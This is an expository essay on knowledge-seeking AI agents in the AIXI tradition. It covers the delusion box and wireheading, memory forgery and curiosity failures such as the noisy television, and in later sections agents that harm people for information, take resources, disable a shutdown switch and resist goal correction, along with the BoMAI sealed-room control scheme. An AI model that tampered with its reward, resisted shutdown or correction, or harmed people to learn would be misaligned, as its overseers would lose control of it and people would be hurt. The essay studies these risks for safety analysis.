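Secondary accounts differ on which environments the agent is optimal in. Leike and Hutter say that both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments. Aslanides states the result for the information-seeking agent in general environments. If its three conditions hold, the argument above supports the claim about general environments, because it doesn't assume that the environment is deterministic.

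### Traps

Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Learning to predict well would not guarantee this, because a trap can be very easy to predict.

Suppose a corridor has two doors. The left door leads to an archive with 20 unread records, each of which contains a yes or a no with equal probability. The right door leads to a sealed cell, where a green light stays on whatever the agent does. An agent that scored itself on the accuracy of its predictions would do best in the cell, where it would never make a mistake.

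For the information-seeking agent, the archive is worth 20 bits and the cell is worth nothing. In the cell, it would still have 20 bits of uncertainty about the records, because its million or so hypotheses would all be as likely as before. It would predict the result of every action, but only because every action there leads to the green light. These predictions do not count as knowledge because they do not rule out any of its hypotheses.

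The result about untaken actions would technically hold for an agent in the cell, since it concerns only the actions the agent could take from now on, not those it could have taken before it went in. The agent avoids the cell because it plans ahead and counts the 20 bits it would lose. An entropy-seeking agent that planned far enough ahead would choose to enter the cell if the light flickered at random.

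The agent can only avoid traps that it foresees, and it will take some risks. Suppose the corridor has another door, which is equally likely to lead to a sealed cell or to a second archive that holds 10 records and that the agent can leave. Opening this door gives the agent an expected 6 bits, 1 from finding out where it leads and 5 from the even chance of getting the archive's 10 bits.

If the agent opens the door at once, it also risks losing the first archive, so it expects a total of 1 + ½ × (10 + 20) = 16 bits. If it reads the first archive and then opens the door, it expects 20 + 6 = 26 bits. With enough time and little discounting, it therefore leaves the dangerous door until last. It still opens the door, because by then it has nothing left to learn elsewhere and so nothing to lose by being trapped. The agent avoids traps to protect future information, not to ensure its own survival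 or prevent damage to anything else.

### When the prior has infinite entropy

The bound on total information gain is useless if the agent's prior has infinite entropy, as the universal prior does. Its weights fall off so slowly that the sum of $K(\nu)\,2^{-K(\nu)}$ over all environments diverges, even though the weights add up to no more than 1. Information gain then can't be defined as a fall in entropy, because that would mean subtracting one infinite number from another.

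The definition as a weighted average of divergences still works. An observation with four possible outcomes can't give more than 2 bits of information, whatever the prior, so the expected gain over a fixed number of steps is finite. If an agent counts every future step equally, two plans may both have infinite value, and the agent then has no basis for choosing between them. A horizon function that gives less weight to later steps prevents this.

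The argument that the agent learns about actions it doesn't take is harder to repair, because it relies on a limit on the total gain. A weaker guarantee still holds for the actions it takes, whose results the agent learns to predict. The universal prior gives the true environment a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the divergences between the true probabilities and the agent's forecasts, summed along the path the agent takes, have an expected total of at most $K(\mu)$ bits.

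A designer can also choose a prior that has finite entropy and still gives every environment some weight, such as one with weights proportional to $2^{-2K(\nu)}$. Under this prior, an environment 10 bits more complex than another is about a million times less likely at the start, compared with about a thousand times under the universal prior. This restores the argument, but the agent begins with a much stronger preference for simple explanations and may take far longer to test complex ones.

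### The gridworld experiments

Orseau and colleagues ran several toy experiments in 2013, and the agent behaved as they expected. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports more detailed results from experiments with AIXIjs, the software in which Aslanides implemented AIXI and its relatives.

The agents move around a maze of 10 × 10 tiles, starting in the top left corner. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions or stand still, and it sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile is a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends on it. Moving over an empty tile gives a reward of −1, and hitting a wall gives −10. The knowledge-seeking agents don't pursue these rewards, though they can learn from them, and their score is the fraction of the maze they explore.

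The agents in the software cannot calculate their best policies exactly, so each one plans by sampling 600 possible futures, six steps ahead. The horizon function gives each step 0.99 times the weight of the one before, so those six steps carry only about 6% of the total weight. This makes the agents much more short-sighted than the ones in the theorems. The reported scores are averages over 50 runs.

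Aslanides tested the attraction to noise directly by adding a tile that produces random observations. The tile can produce so many different observations that each is less probable than anything the agent expects to see elsewhere. The entropy-seeking agent and the square agent, the other early version, both stayed at the tile instead of exploring, while the information-seeking agent explored normally.

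In the ordinary maze, the results depended on what the agents already knew. In one version, they knew the whole layout and had 100 equally likely hypotheses about where the dispenser was, or 6.6 bits of uncertainty. Once an agent found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn. The dispenser's random rewards were then the only source of entropy in the maze, at 0.81 bits per step, so the entropy-seeking and square agents stayed there. Every action had zero value for the information-seeking agent, so it wandered at random and explored slightly more of the maze. This is weak evidence that it explores better, since the lead came from random moves.

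The other version, in which the agents did not know the layout, is a better test. They estimated separately for each tile whether it was a wall and how often it gave a reward. All three explored more than before, and the information-seeking agent explored much more than the other two. In one run, it had reached the dispenser and moved on by step 172, and by step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze. Aslanides shows another run in which it had visited every reachable tile well before step 200. It could still learn after that, because each further visit to a tile improved its estimate of how often that tile gave a reward.

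Information gain was also more practical to use in the software, because the planner requires the range of possible utilities in advance. The agent's initial uncertainty caps information gain, but surprise has no upper limit in general, so the entropy-seeking agent needed an arbitrary one.

Aslanides could not explain why, in the version with 100 hypotheses, the entropy-seeking and square agents earned much more reward than a version of AIXI that was trying to maximise it. Part of the reason is that the only noise in the maze came from the tile that gave reward, and an agent that stays there earns 75 per step on average. It is not clear why the reward-seeking agent did so badly. An evaluator who looked only at rewards would have ranked the agents that got stuck on noise above the one built to earn rewards.

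### Computing the agent

The information-seeking agent is uncomputable if it considers every computable environment. Leike and Hutter worked out how uncomputable it is when its lifetime is finite, and their results are the same for the entropy-seeking agent.

A policy that comes within any fixed margin $\varepsilon$ of the best value is limit computable, meaning that a program's guesses about the right action eventually settle. To find an exactly optimal policy by the same method, the program would also need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Even then, it would only produce guesses that eventually settle.

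Ties between actions make exact optimality harder. The program can only estimate each action's value, and its estimates improve over time. If two actions have the same value, which estimate is higher may keep changing, so a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate may never settle on one. A program that accepts a small loss can stick with either. Leike and Hutter have not proved that an exactly optimal policy needs the oracle. They list whether their bound can be improved as an open question, and expect that it can't.

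They also used the agent to correct AIXI's tendency to explore too little. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, switches between seeking information and seeking reward. At each decision, it calculates how much information it can expect to gain. If the amount is above a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, it follows the information-seeking policy for a while. Otherwise, it takes one step to maximise reward. The threshold falls toward zero over time, so the agent never permanently stops exploring.

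BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable random environments, which means that its average shortfall in reward goes to zero. This requires exploration to take up a vanishing share of its time. As a rough guide, if the total information to be gained is limited, the agent can have at most a constant times $1/\varepsilon_t$ bursts of exploration by time $t$. If each burst lasts $H_t$ steps, exploration takes up at most about $H_t/(t\,\varepsilon_t)$ of its time. Leike and Hutter require this ratio to go to zero, and show that a version of BayesExp with nearly optimal policies is then weakly asymptotically optimal and limit computable.

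The length of a burst depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the weight of future steps falls by a fixed factor per step, the agent looks about equally far ahead throughout its life, and the condition can be met. Under some other horizon functions, an agent looks further ahead in proportion to its age. Its bursts of exploration would then grow as fast as its lifetime, so no weakly optimal agent exists.

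### The noisy television

Practical learning systems have a version of the same defect, known as the noisy television problem. Many systems that learn by trial and error rarely receive a reward, so researchers give them an extra one for curiosity. They commonly give it whenever the system fails to predict its next observation. In a maze, this leads the system to rooms it hasn't seen. But if a television on one wall shows static, the system can never predict the next image, so it can keep collecting the extra reward by watching.

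Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this in 2018 by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the system an action that switched to a random channel. The system learned much more slowly. Rewarding only surprises that the system had some control over would not have helped, because its own action caused each change of picture.

A reward for information gain avoids the problem in principle, because static stops changing the system's beliefs once it has learned that the static is random. VIME, which Houthooft and colleagues introduced in 2016, is one approximation of this reward for neural networks. It rewards a network for changes in its beliefs about how the environment works. Another approach rewards learning progress, meaning a fall in prediction error over time. The error on static stays high, so there is no progress to reward.

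These methods depend on how well a system can tell noise from patterns it has not yet learned. Suppose the television shows the output of a deterministic program that scrambles a secret 1,000-bit number. An ideal information-seeking agent could learn up to about 1,000 bits from the screen by working out the number. It could then predict every image and would stop watching. A neural network that can't work out the number can't distinguish the screen from real static, so it should leave even though there is a great deal to learn. It may also keep watching real static if it overestimates how much it will learn.

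The general difficulty was still unsolved in September 2026. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) reviews rewards that a system computes from its own observations, including curiosity, learning progress and information gain, and concludes that the existing ones fail in characteristic ways. Belikov suggests combining several of them, and proposes experiments in which resources such as energy are limited, so a system can't repeat the same behaviour forever. A system that only watched static would then run out of energy, which might get it away from the screen. But this would not correct the mistake in what the system values, so it could go back to the static as soon as it had enough energy.

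## Whether knowledge can be faked as reward can

A system that watches television static gets its curiosity reward from a source its designers did not intend. An agent that could alter its own sensors would not need the television, because it could show itself whatever gave it the most utility. In 2011, Ring and Orseau argued that agents seeking reward, a goal or correct predictions would all use this ability to deceive themselves, but that a knowledge-seeking agent would not.

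The worry that reward can be faked is older. According to a wiki entry by Dixon-Luinenburg and AlexMennen (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control the channel through which its users reward it. Researchers call this wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

### The delusion box

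A delusion box is an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. Each of the agent's actions has two parts: an ordinary action, which goes to the outside world, and a program $d$, which goes to the box. The outside world returns an observation $o^e$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives

$$o = d(o^e).$$

The initial program passes every observation through unchanged. The agent can replace it with one that always shows a full score or a blank screen. The outside world has no access to the program, so it cannot react when the agent alters its own observations.

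The agent has to discover the box by exploring, and $P$ is the probability it assigns to the box's existence. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for $P$ to be as high as their arguments require. In practice, the box could be any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

### Reward, goals and predictions

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it tries this, it expects more than $P \times 1$ per step. If it doesn't, it expects some average reward $r$ in worlds that have a box, and at most 1 in worlds that don't, so its expectation is below $P r + (1-P)$. Using the box is better once

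$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.67. An agent that already earns 0.9 without the box needs to be 91% sure that the box exists, since it has less to gain.

These thresholds are conservative because they are calculated for an agent that would earn the full reward in a world without a box. If the agent would earn 0.5 in either kind of world, any probability above 0.5 is enough.

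The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations match its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose it could reach the goal outside the box in 10 steps, or use the box to fake the matching observations in 3. The real goal is worth $2^{-10}$, or 1/1024, and the faked one is worth $2^{-3}$, or 1/8, if the box exists. If $P$ is the probability that the box exists, the agent uses it when $P/8$ exceeds 1/1024, or when $P$ exceeds 1/128 (about 0.008). If faking the goal took as long as reaching it, the box would give the agent no advantage.

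The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. By Ring and Orseau's rough estimate, each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining weight, so an agent makes about $-\log_2 w$ mistakes before it settles on a hypothesis of weight $w$. Suppose all the environments with a delusion box have a combined weight of 1/16, and the true one has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. The agent will make about 4 mistakes before it concludes that it has a box, but about 1,000 before it learns how its world works. It will find the box first and program it to show something predictable, such as an endless string of zeros.

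The reward-seeking agent only has to change its reward signal, so it can still see everything else. The other two agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

### Why a knowledge-seeking agent looks outside

In a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau said that knowledge, unlike reward, "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". The agent can't add new knowledge to its own observations, because it already knows what it would add.

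Ring and Orseau's argument for this concerns the square version of the agent, which tries to make the probability of its history, $\rho(h)$, as low as possible. It has four premises:

1. The agent knows which program it has sent to the box and can work out what the program will show.
2. Every environment that has a box would show the same thing, so the output cannot rule any of them out. However long the agent uses the box, $\rho(h)$ stays at or above the combined weight of these environments.
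3. The true environment is only one of them, so its own weight is lower.
4. Observations from the outside world can rule out the others and bring $\rho(h)$ down towards that lower weight.

With the weights from the last example, an agent that looks only at its own programs can't get $\rho(h)$ below 1/16, so it gets at most 4 bits of surprise. An agent that also looks outside could get up to 1,000 bits. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box".

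The word "consistently" matters, because the agent may use the box now and then. If the agent is 90% sure that the box works, and the screen would look different if the box didn't work, trying it once yields an expected 0.47 bits of information. After that the agent knows whether the box works, and using it again yields no more information.

Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", because they could not always give proofs. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard likewise says in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the three arguments for the other agents "are not complete proofs though they are written formally".

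The statement about knowledge also covers only the informed agent, which already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to behave similarly. Orseau proved that the learner's value approaches the informed agent's in deterministic worlds, but two agents can get nearly equal value from different actions, especially once there is little left to discover. Applying the premises directly to the learner is simpler. Once it is sure how the box works, it expects no surprise from a known program, so any outside observation it is unsure about is worth more.

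Ring and Orseau's agent values only what it will know a fixed number of steps from now. Unless its horizon function gives some weight to every step, it could still put off exploring and stay in the delusion box, just as it can put off opening a closed box forever.

There is a stronger argument about the information-seeking agent, which Ring and Orseau do not give. For any plan that uses a box the agent fully understands, the agent could instead leave the box off, look at the real observations, calculate what the box would have shown, and take the same outside actions as in the plan. The outside world would follow the same course, since it never had access to the program. The agent would then know everything it would have learned with the box, plus the real observations.

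This is an application of the data processing inequality, the standard result that no transformation of data, deterministic or random, can increase the information the data carry about something else. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the inequality and then examines its limits.

### Noise inside the box

The argument for the early agents fails if the box can produce random observations, because the agent then knows the program but can't predict its output. Suppose there are four possible observations. A program that picks one uniformly at random gives the entropy-seeking agent 2 bits of surprise at every step, which is the highest expected surprise possible, so the agent has no reason to look outside the box. The same is true of the square agent, whose expected utility for a single observation is also highest when all four are equally likely.

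In the interview, Orseau concedes that the 2011 agent may treat noise as information and stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this "self-delusion". In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard accordingly makes the claim conditional. He says the agent may prefer the outside world if it cannot predict that world and if the box's programs cannot produce all observations at random with equal probability.

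Using the information-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues avoids the first condition, because that agent gives a coin-tossing program no value. Hibbard's second condition still applies. An agent that can already predict everything outside the box has nothing to learn there, so it has no preference between the world and the box. It may use the box, but it gives up no knowledge by doing so.

### False beliefs and false memories

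A knowledge-seeking agent maximises a score that measures how its beliefs change, whether or not they become more accurate. This score differs from knowledge, which philosophers would say cannot, by definition, be faked. *Knowledge and surprise* (Nagel, 2023) describes knowledge as factive, meaning that a person can only know what is true.

The biased button from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose its true chance of showing heads is 0.1, and the first press happens to show heads. The agent's belief in the false hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and it records an information gain of 0.53 bits even though its beliefs have moved away from the truth. But the agent cannot plan to exploit this. By its own calculation, a press has a 90% chance of moving its beliefs towards the truth, whichever hypothesis is correct. If it expected a plan to mislead it, the results would not change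 its beliefs.

Someone else could still mislead a knowledge-seeking agent. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring consider environments that can rewrite an agent's memory of its past actions and observations. The agent can check its memory in one way, by working out what it would have done at each point in the remembered history. If the memory contains an action the agent would not have taken, the memory is fake.

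A careful forger can pass this test by letting the agent's memory grow for a while, deleting the last part, and changing the final observation that remains. The agent would have taken every action still in the memory, and the forger can repeat the process indefinitely. To rule this out, Orseau and Ring give the agent a reliable watch, so that the number of remembered steps must match the time that has passed.

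A forger that alters an agent's memory has to invent whole histories, including the agent's actions, so it has to predict what the agent would do. The argument is that it can keep doing this indefinitely to agents that seek reward or correct predictions, because both can settle into predictable behaviour. By the same argument, it can alter a knowledge-seeking agent's memory only finitely many times before a mistake reveals the forgery. If the knowledge-seeking agent's actions were predictable, two worlds could differ only in the result of an action that the agent never takes. The agent would then never discover the difference, which would contradict Orseau's convergence proof.

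Orseau and Ring note a weakness in this argument. A forger might not need to predict anything if it could turn a genuine history into a false one by a mechanical change, such as swapping symbols, and they have not ruled this out. The result also gives limited protection because a finite number of alterations could still be large.

An agent that could erase its own memory might also cheat, though their analysis doesn't cover this case. Suppose the agent reads an archive containing 20 bits of information, erases its memory of the archive, and reads it again. If its score adds up the information gained from each reading and ignores what it forgets, it can gain 20 bits per round forever. If its score is the total fall in uncertainty since the start, erasing the memory lowers the score by 20 bits and the second reading only restores them. The second score removes the incentive to erase memory,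 but the designer has to choose it.

### Whether other utilities are as hard to fake

Orseau also suggested that knowledge may be the only non-trivial utility that an agent cannot fake, though he was "not 100% sure". Hibbard's work gives a reason to doubt this. He proposes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent should apply its utility function to its model of the world rather than to its observations.

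For example, an agent might want as many lamps as possible to be lit. If it programmed the box to show a thousand lit lamps, its model would include that change and predict that the real lamps were still dark, so the plan would have no value. Hibbard accepts that this requires an accurate model, but points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. It might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

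Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the reward an agent observes from the inner reward, which it would have observed without tampering. Their agent treats reward as evidence about what it should value, and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to tamper with that evidence. A knowledge-seeking agent is therefore probably not unique in resisting the delusion box, but it has the advantage that nobody has to tell it which features of the world matter.

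### Surprise from hard calculations

All of these arguments assume that the agent has unlimited computing power, so it knows a program's output as soon as it knows the program. A real agent has limited computing power and can know a program without knowing its output. *Logical Uncertainty*, by Bloom and Demski, uses the example of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd. The answer is fixed, but someone who cannot calculate the digit can reasonably give a probability of 0.5 that it is odd. A real agent could ask the box for digits like this one and be surprised by them, even though it chose the program itself.

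Finzi and colleagues provide a way to measure this kind of surprise. They divide the information in a set of data into two parts, relative to an observer with a fixed amount of computing time. They consider only programs that run within that time and look for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting the program's length and the bits still needed to specify the data. The bits still needed are the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer. The program's length is what they call epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can learn.

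A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string. Suppose it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. For an ideal observer, the string has at most 256 bits of entropy. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to practical amounts of computing time, nearly all of the million bits look random, and there is almost no structure to learn.

Extending these results to the delusion box is an inference. A limited entropy-seeking agent could run a pseudorandom generator in the box and keep surprising itself for as long as it liked, provided it didn't know the seed. The program could take the seed from the real observation, which the box then hides from the agent. An agent that valued only learnable structure would have no reason to do this, because it would find almost none in the generator's output.

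Other programs do produce structure. Finzi and colleagues tested three cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change by a fixed rule. The rule sets a cell's next value using only its current value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps.

| Rule | How training went | Apparent randomness | Learnable structure |
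|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicted the result | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The model kept improving with more computation | Medium | High |

Nagel describes a curious agent, devised by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that would lose interest in a dark room because it learns everything there at once, and in white noise because it can make no progress. Rule 54 would keep it interested. A limited agent of this kind could therefore run rule 54 in its delusion box and go on learning without observing the outside world.

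The agent would be learning something true, so it is hard to call its knowledge fake. But the knowledge would be about mathematics, and the designers wanted the agent to learn about its world. They could give it credit only for information about which environment it is in. Every hypothesis about the environment agrees on how rule 54 works, so running the rule in the box would then earn no credit.

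That reply is difficult to apply to an agent with limited computation. To test a hypothesis, the agent has to work out what the hypothesis predicts, which may take a hard calculation, so some of its mathematics also teaches it about the world. The box can even help with this. If the agent receives an encrypted radio signal that it can't decode, a box running a program that decodes it would teach the agent more about the world than the raw signal does. The earlier argument for leaving the box off does not apply, because it assumed that the agent could do the box's calculations itself. A designer would have to decide which calculations count, and Orseau's convergence proof does not help with that decision because it is about an agent with unlimited computation.

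### Building things in order to study them

An agent could also produce things to learn about without a delusion box, by building a complicated machine in the outside world and watching what it does. This is no more useful than the box to an ideal agent that knows the machine's parts and the laws they follow, because it can already predict the machine's behaviour. If the agent lacks some of that knowledge, the machine is an experiment, like a particle accelerator, and the agent learns about the world by watching it.

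In a deterministic world, an ideal agent's total surprise is at most $K(\mu)$ bits. Building things also can't raise this limit, because the world's shortest program already determines how every possible machine would behave.

Something with a short description can give a limited agent far more to learn than the description's length suggests. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned chess from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, but what the system learned takes up megabytes. Finzi and colleagues also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the structure available to a limited observer grows without bound as the amount of data increases. The growth they can prove is only logarithmic in the length of the data, but it means a limited agent could keep finding new things to study in what it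 had built.

Ring and Orseau expect the agent to prefer the outside world because the world is more complex than anything the agent puts in the box. A limited agent's preference would depend on where it could learn fastest. In a bare room with a powerful computer, it would probably learn fastest from the computer.

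## What a knowledge-seeking agent would do to the world around it

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence, because it keeps studying the real world when other agents would deceive themselves. But the agent also acts on the world it studies, and its utility function gives no weight to anyone's welfare.

Some people think that curiosity would lead an agent to protect humanity even if nobody taught it ethics. Their argument has three premises: people are an unusually rich source of information, destroying something destroys the information it holds, and an agent that wants only to learn avoids losing information. If all three are true, the agent will preserve people.

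Elon Musk made this case in July 2023 while describing plans for his AI company, xAI. He said that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity (Fortune, 2023). He wanted to train xAI's models to be "maximally curious". NBC San Diego reported that he preferred this to "trying to explicitly program morality into AI", which he said would require judgment calls.

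Two years later, in July 2025, Musk said that AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, and that he wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). This was a prediction about AI in general, and it gives no further reason to think that curiosity is safe.

The knowledge-seeking agent is a good test of the 2023 argument because it is as curious as an agent can be.

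### What people would be worth to the agent

The hopeful argument holds for information the agent has not yet collected. An agent that plans far enough ahead will not burn an archive it hasn't read. If it still has a lot to learn from people, it has a reason to protect them from an asteroid or from its own accidents.

But the agent can also learn about something by taking it apart. Suppose that watching a village would give it 10 bits of information a day for ten years, while a scan would destroy the village and give 5,000 bits at once. If the agent counts every day equally, watching is worth 36,500 bits, so it leaves the village intact. If each day counts 1% less than the day before, watching is worth only about 1,000 bits, and the agent chooses the scan.

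Making the agent patient wouldn't protect the village permanently, either. After ten years of watching, the agent could still use the scan to learn whatever it had missed. The agent in the corridor likewise left the dangerous door until last and then opened it. And if the scan would reveal everything that watching could, even a patient agent would have no reason to watch first.

What the agent fully understands has no further value to it. This can be true even of people, who keep doing new things. Suppose a couple is choosing a name for their baby, and every hypothesis the agent still considers gives each of ten names a 10% chance. The choice is noise, and an information-seeking agent gains nothing by waiting to hear it. An entropy-seeking agent would value hearing the name, but no more than seeing the roll of a ten-sided die.

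Musk's comparison between humanity and the rest of the solar system is also the wrong one for this agent. It compares people with rocks as they are now, but the agent could rearrange both into telescopes, particle accelerators, new kinds of organism or a society of other AIs. For the argument to work, the agent would have to learn more from people than from anything else it could build with the resources they need to live.

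Information has diminishing returns, so a defender could argue that people might always be worth keeping. The agent would learn less from its thousandth particle accelerator than from its first, and people are very different from accelerators. This is the best reason for hope, but the returns from studying people diminish too. An agent that had studied a million people in detail would learn little about human beings from the next million. It might therefore keep only a sample of people, or only a record of them.

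The agent also has no reason to leave that sample undisturbed, because people living quietly reveal little about how they would react to a famine or a new disease. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that, when asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives every living person tumours to run medical trials. Russell's system runs the trials to find a cure, but a knowledge-seeking agent would have a reason to run them for the results alone whenever they were the most informative experiment it could do.

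Whether the agent would harm people would depend on its horizon function, its prior and the experiments available to it. With some combinations of these, it would leave people alone for a very long time, but only while that was the best way to learn.

### Resources and survival

Learning also takes resources. Telescopes need materials, and an agent with limited computing power needs energy to think. People use the same land, metals and electricity, so the agent could have a reason to take them even if it had no interest in people.

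A knowledge-seeking agent also needs to stay in working order. In the standard model, the agent's mind is outside the environment, so nothing in the world can alter its program. Orseau pointed out in Muehlhauser's interview that even this agent can predict that a falling anvil would crush its sensors and cut off its information. A real agent's program would be stored on a computer, where other people could change it. Orseau expected future systems to face "a gigantic number of cracking and modification attempts".

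Ring and Orseau studied what agents would do in this situation. In their companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the environment can only read the agent's code. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, it can also rewrite the code. At each step, the agent also proposes the next version of its code, and the environment returns the code that will run. If the new code no longer pursues the agent's utility, the agent has in effect died.

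Ring and Orseau compare each agent with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can give itself the maximum reward forever, as long as nobody changes its code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the ideal version of this agent behaves exactly like a survival agent.

The knowledge-seeking agent also has to prevent the environment from changing its code, because otherwise it could not go on choosing informative actions. But Ring and Orseau argue that it is not just a survival agent. Their argument is about a related agent that gets a utility of 1 each time an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that this agent would see only predictable observations after a change to its code, so it has to stay intact to be surprised. It also has to seek out surprises, since it could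 stay intact where nothing surprising happens. They do not give a separate proof for the knowledge-seeking agent, and say only that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous".

Whether a knowledge-seeking agent resists being shut down can depend on how much it has left to learn. Suppose it has 20 records left to read, each worth 1 bit, and can read one per step. Its operators will switch it off after 12 steps, and disabling the switch takes 2 steps. The agent gets 12 bits if it leaves the switch alone and all 20 if it disables the switch first, so it disables the switch if it discounts future information only slightly. With only 10 records left, it could read them all before the shutdown and would have no reason to touch the switch. A survival agent would disable the switch in both cases.

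The real world contains far more than 20 records, so a knowledge-seeking agent would usually be in the first situation. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might protect itself by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and a knowledge-seeking agent would have the same options.

The agent would also resist having its goal corrected. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the ability to modify itself is harmless to an agent only if the agent foresees the consequences of a modification and judges the future by its current utility function. A knowledge-seeking agent that meets both conditions will not give up its curiosity, because a version of itself that cared about something else would learn less. For the same reason, it would object if its designers tried to make it care about people.

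### Exploring a dangerous world

An agent that explores thoroughly can also do damage by accident, including to itself. In 2020, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter studied reward-seeking agents that are certain to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones. They proved that, with probability one, such an agent eventually gets itself destroyed or becomes incapacitated, assuming, roughly, that the true environment never becomes so good that nothing could be better. The agent has to keep trying everything, because anything it neglects might have started to lead to something better.

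The theorem doesn't apply directly to a knowledge-seeking agent, which has no reward to maximise and puts off the traps it can foresee. But an experiment that poisoned the atmosphere would not be a trap for a machine that doesn't breathe, because the machine could still act. The agent would count people's deaths as a loss only to the extent that it lost information.

One way to make exploration safer is to let a person do it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a reward-seeking agent, BoMAI, that works in episodes of fixed length. In most episodes, it takes the actions that its most probable model of the world predicts will earn the most reward. In the others, a human mentor chooses every action and the agent learns from the results.

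Information gain determines how often the mentor takes over. Before episode $i$, the agent calculates $G_i$, the information it expects to gain about the world and about the mentor's policy if the mentor is in control. The mentor then takes over with probability

$$p_i = \min\{1,\ \eta\, G_i\},$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The more the agent expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer.

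The mentor's share of the work shrinks over time because the agent has a limited amount to learn. The agent expects to gain at least $p_i G_i$ from episode $i$, where $p_i$ is the chance that the mentor takes over and $G_i$ is the gain if that happens. Since $p_i$ is never more than $\eta G_i$, this is at least $p_i^2/\eta$. The gains from all episodes can't add up to more than $H$, the entropy of the agent's prior, so the agent expects the sum of all the $p_i^2$ to be at most $\eta H$.

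For example, if $H$ is 100 bits and $\eta$ is 0.1, the sum is at most 10. The agent then expects no more than 1,000 episodes in which the mentor has at least a 10% chance of taking over. The guarantee for the real world is weaker. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a longer version of the work, divides the limit by the prior weight of the true environment and the true mentor's policy. If their combined weight is one in a thousand, the limit in the example rises to a million episodes. The argument also requires a prior with finite entropy, which rules out the universal prior.

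Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. BoMAI never explores on its own initiative, so the mentor chooses every experiment, and the mentor can still make mistakes.

BoMAI is harmless because of how its episodes are set up, not because it seeks information gain. Its computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. By then the agent has received all the reward it can get in that episode, and it maximizes reward only within the current episode. Once it has learned how this arrangement works, it has no incentive to change the outside world.

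The same methods would be hard to use for a knowledge-seeking agent. BoMAI can hand exploration to a mentor because exploration isn't its goal. A knowledge-seeking agent does nothing but explore, so the mentor would do nearly all of its work at first, and the agent would take over only when there was little left to learn. A sealed room would limit the agent's influence, but it would also cut the agent off from most of what its designers might want it to study.

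### Whether curiosity is a drive for power

So far, power has been a means to knowledge. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make the stronger claim that an agent can seek power as a direct result of curiosity, even when power doesn't immediately increase its reward. They base this on empowerment, which is roughly how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next.

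"Universal AI Maximizes Variational Empowerment" argues that curiosity and the pursuit of reward both lead to power-seeking. It studies Self-AIXI, an agent that approximates AIXI by predicting its own future behaviour instead of planning over every possible future. The paper adds a penalty for the divergence between the best policy and the policy that Self-AIXI predicts for itself, then shows that the same divergence appears in a formula for variational empowerment, an estimate of empowerment that is easier to calculate. It argues that the divergence disappears as the agent improves, so the agent ends up maximising empowerment.

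Some of the steps are better supported than others. Earlier work proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's under suitable conditions, but the two policies may still differ, because different actions can be equally good. Variational empowerment equals the agent's actual empowerment minus the divergence, which follows from algebra. When the divergence falls to zero, this estimate rises to match the actual empowerment, which does not change.

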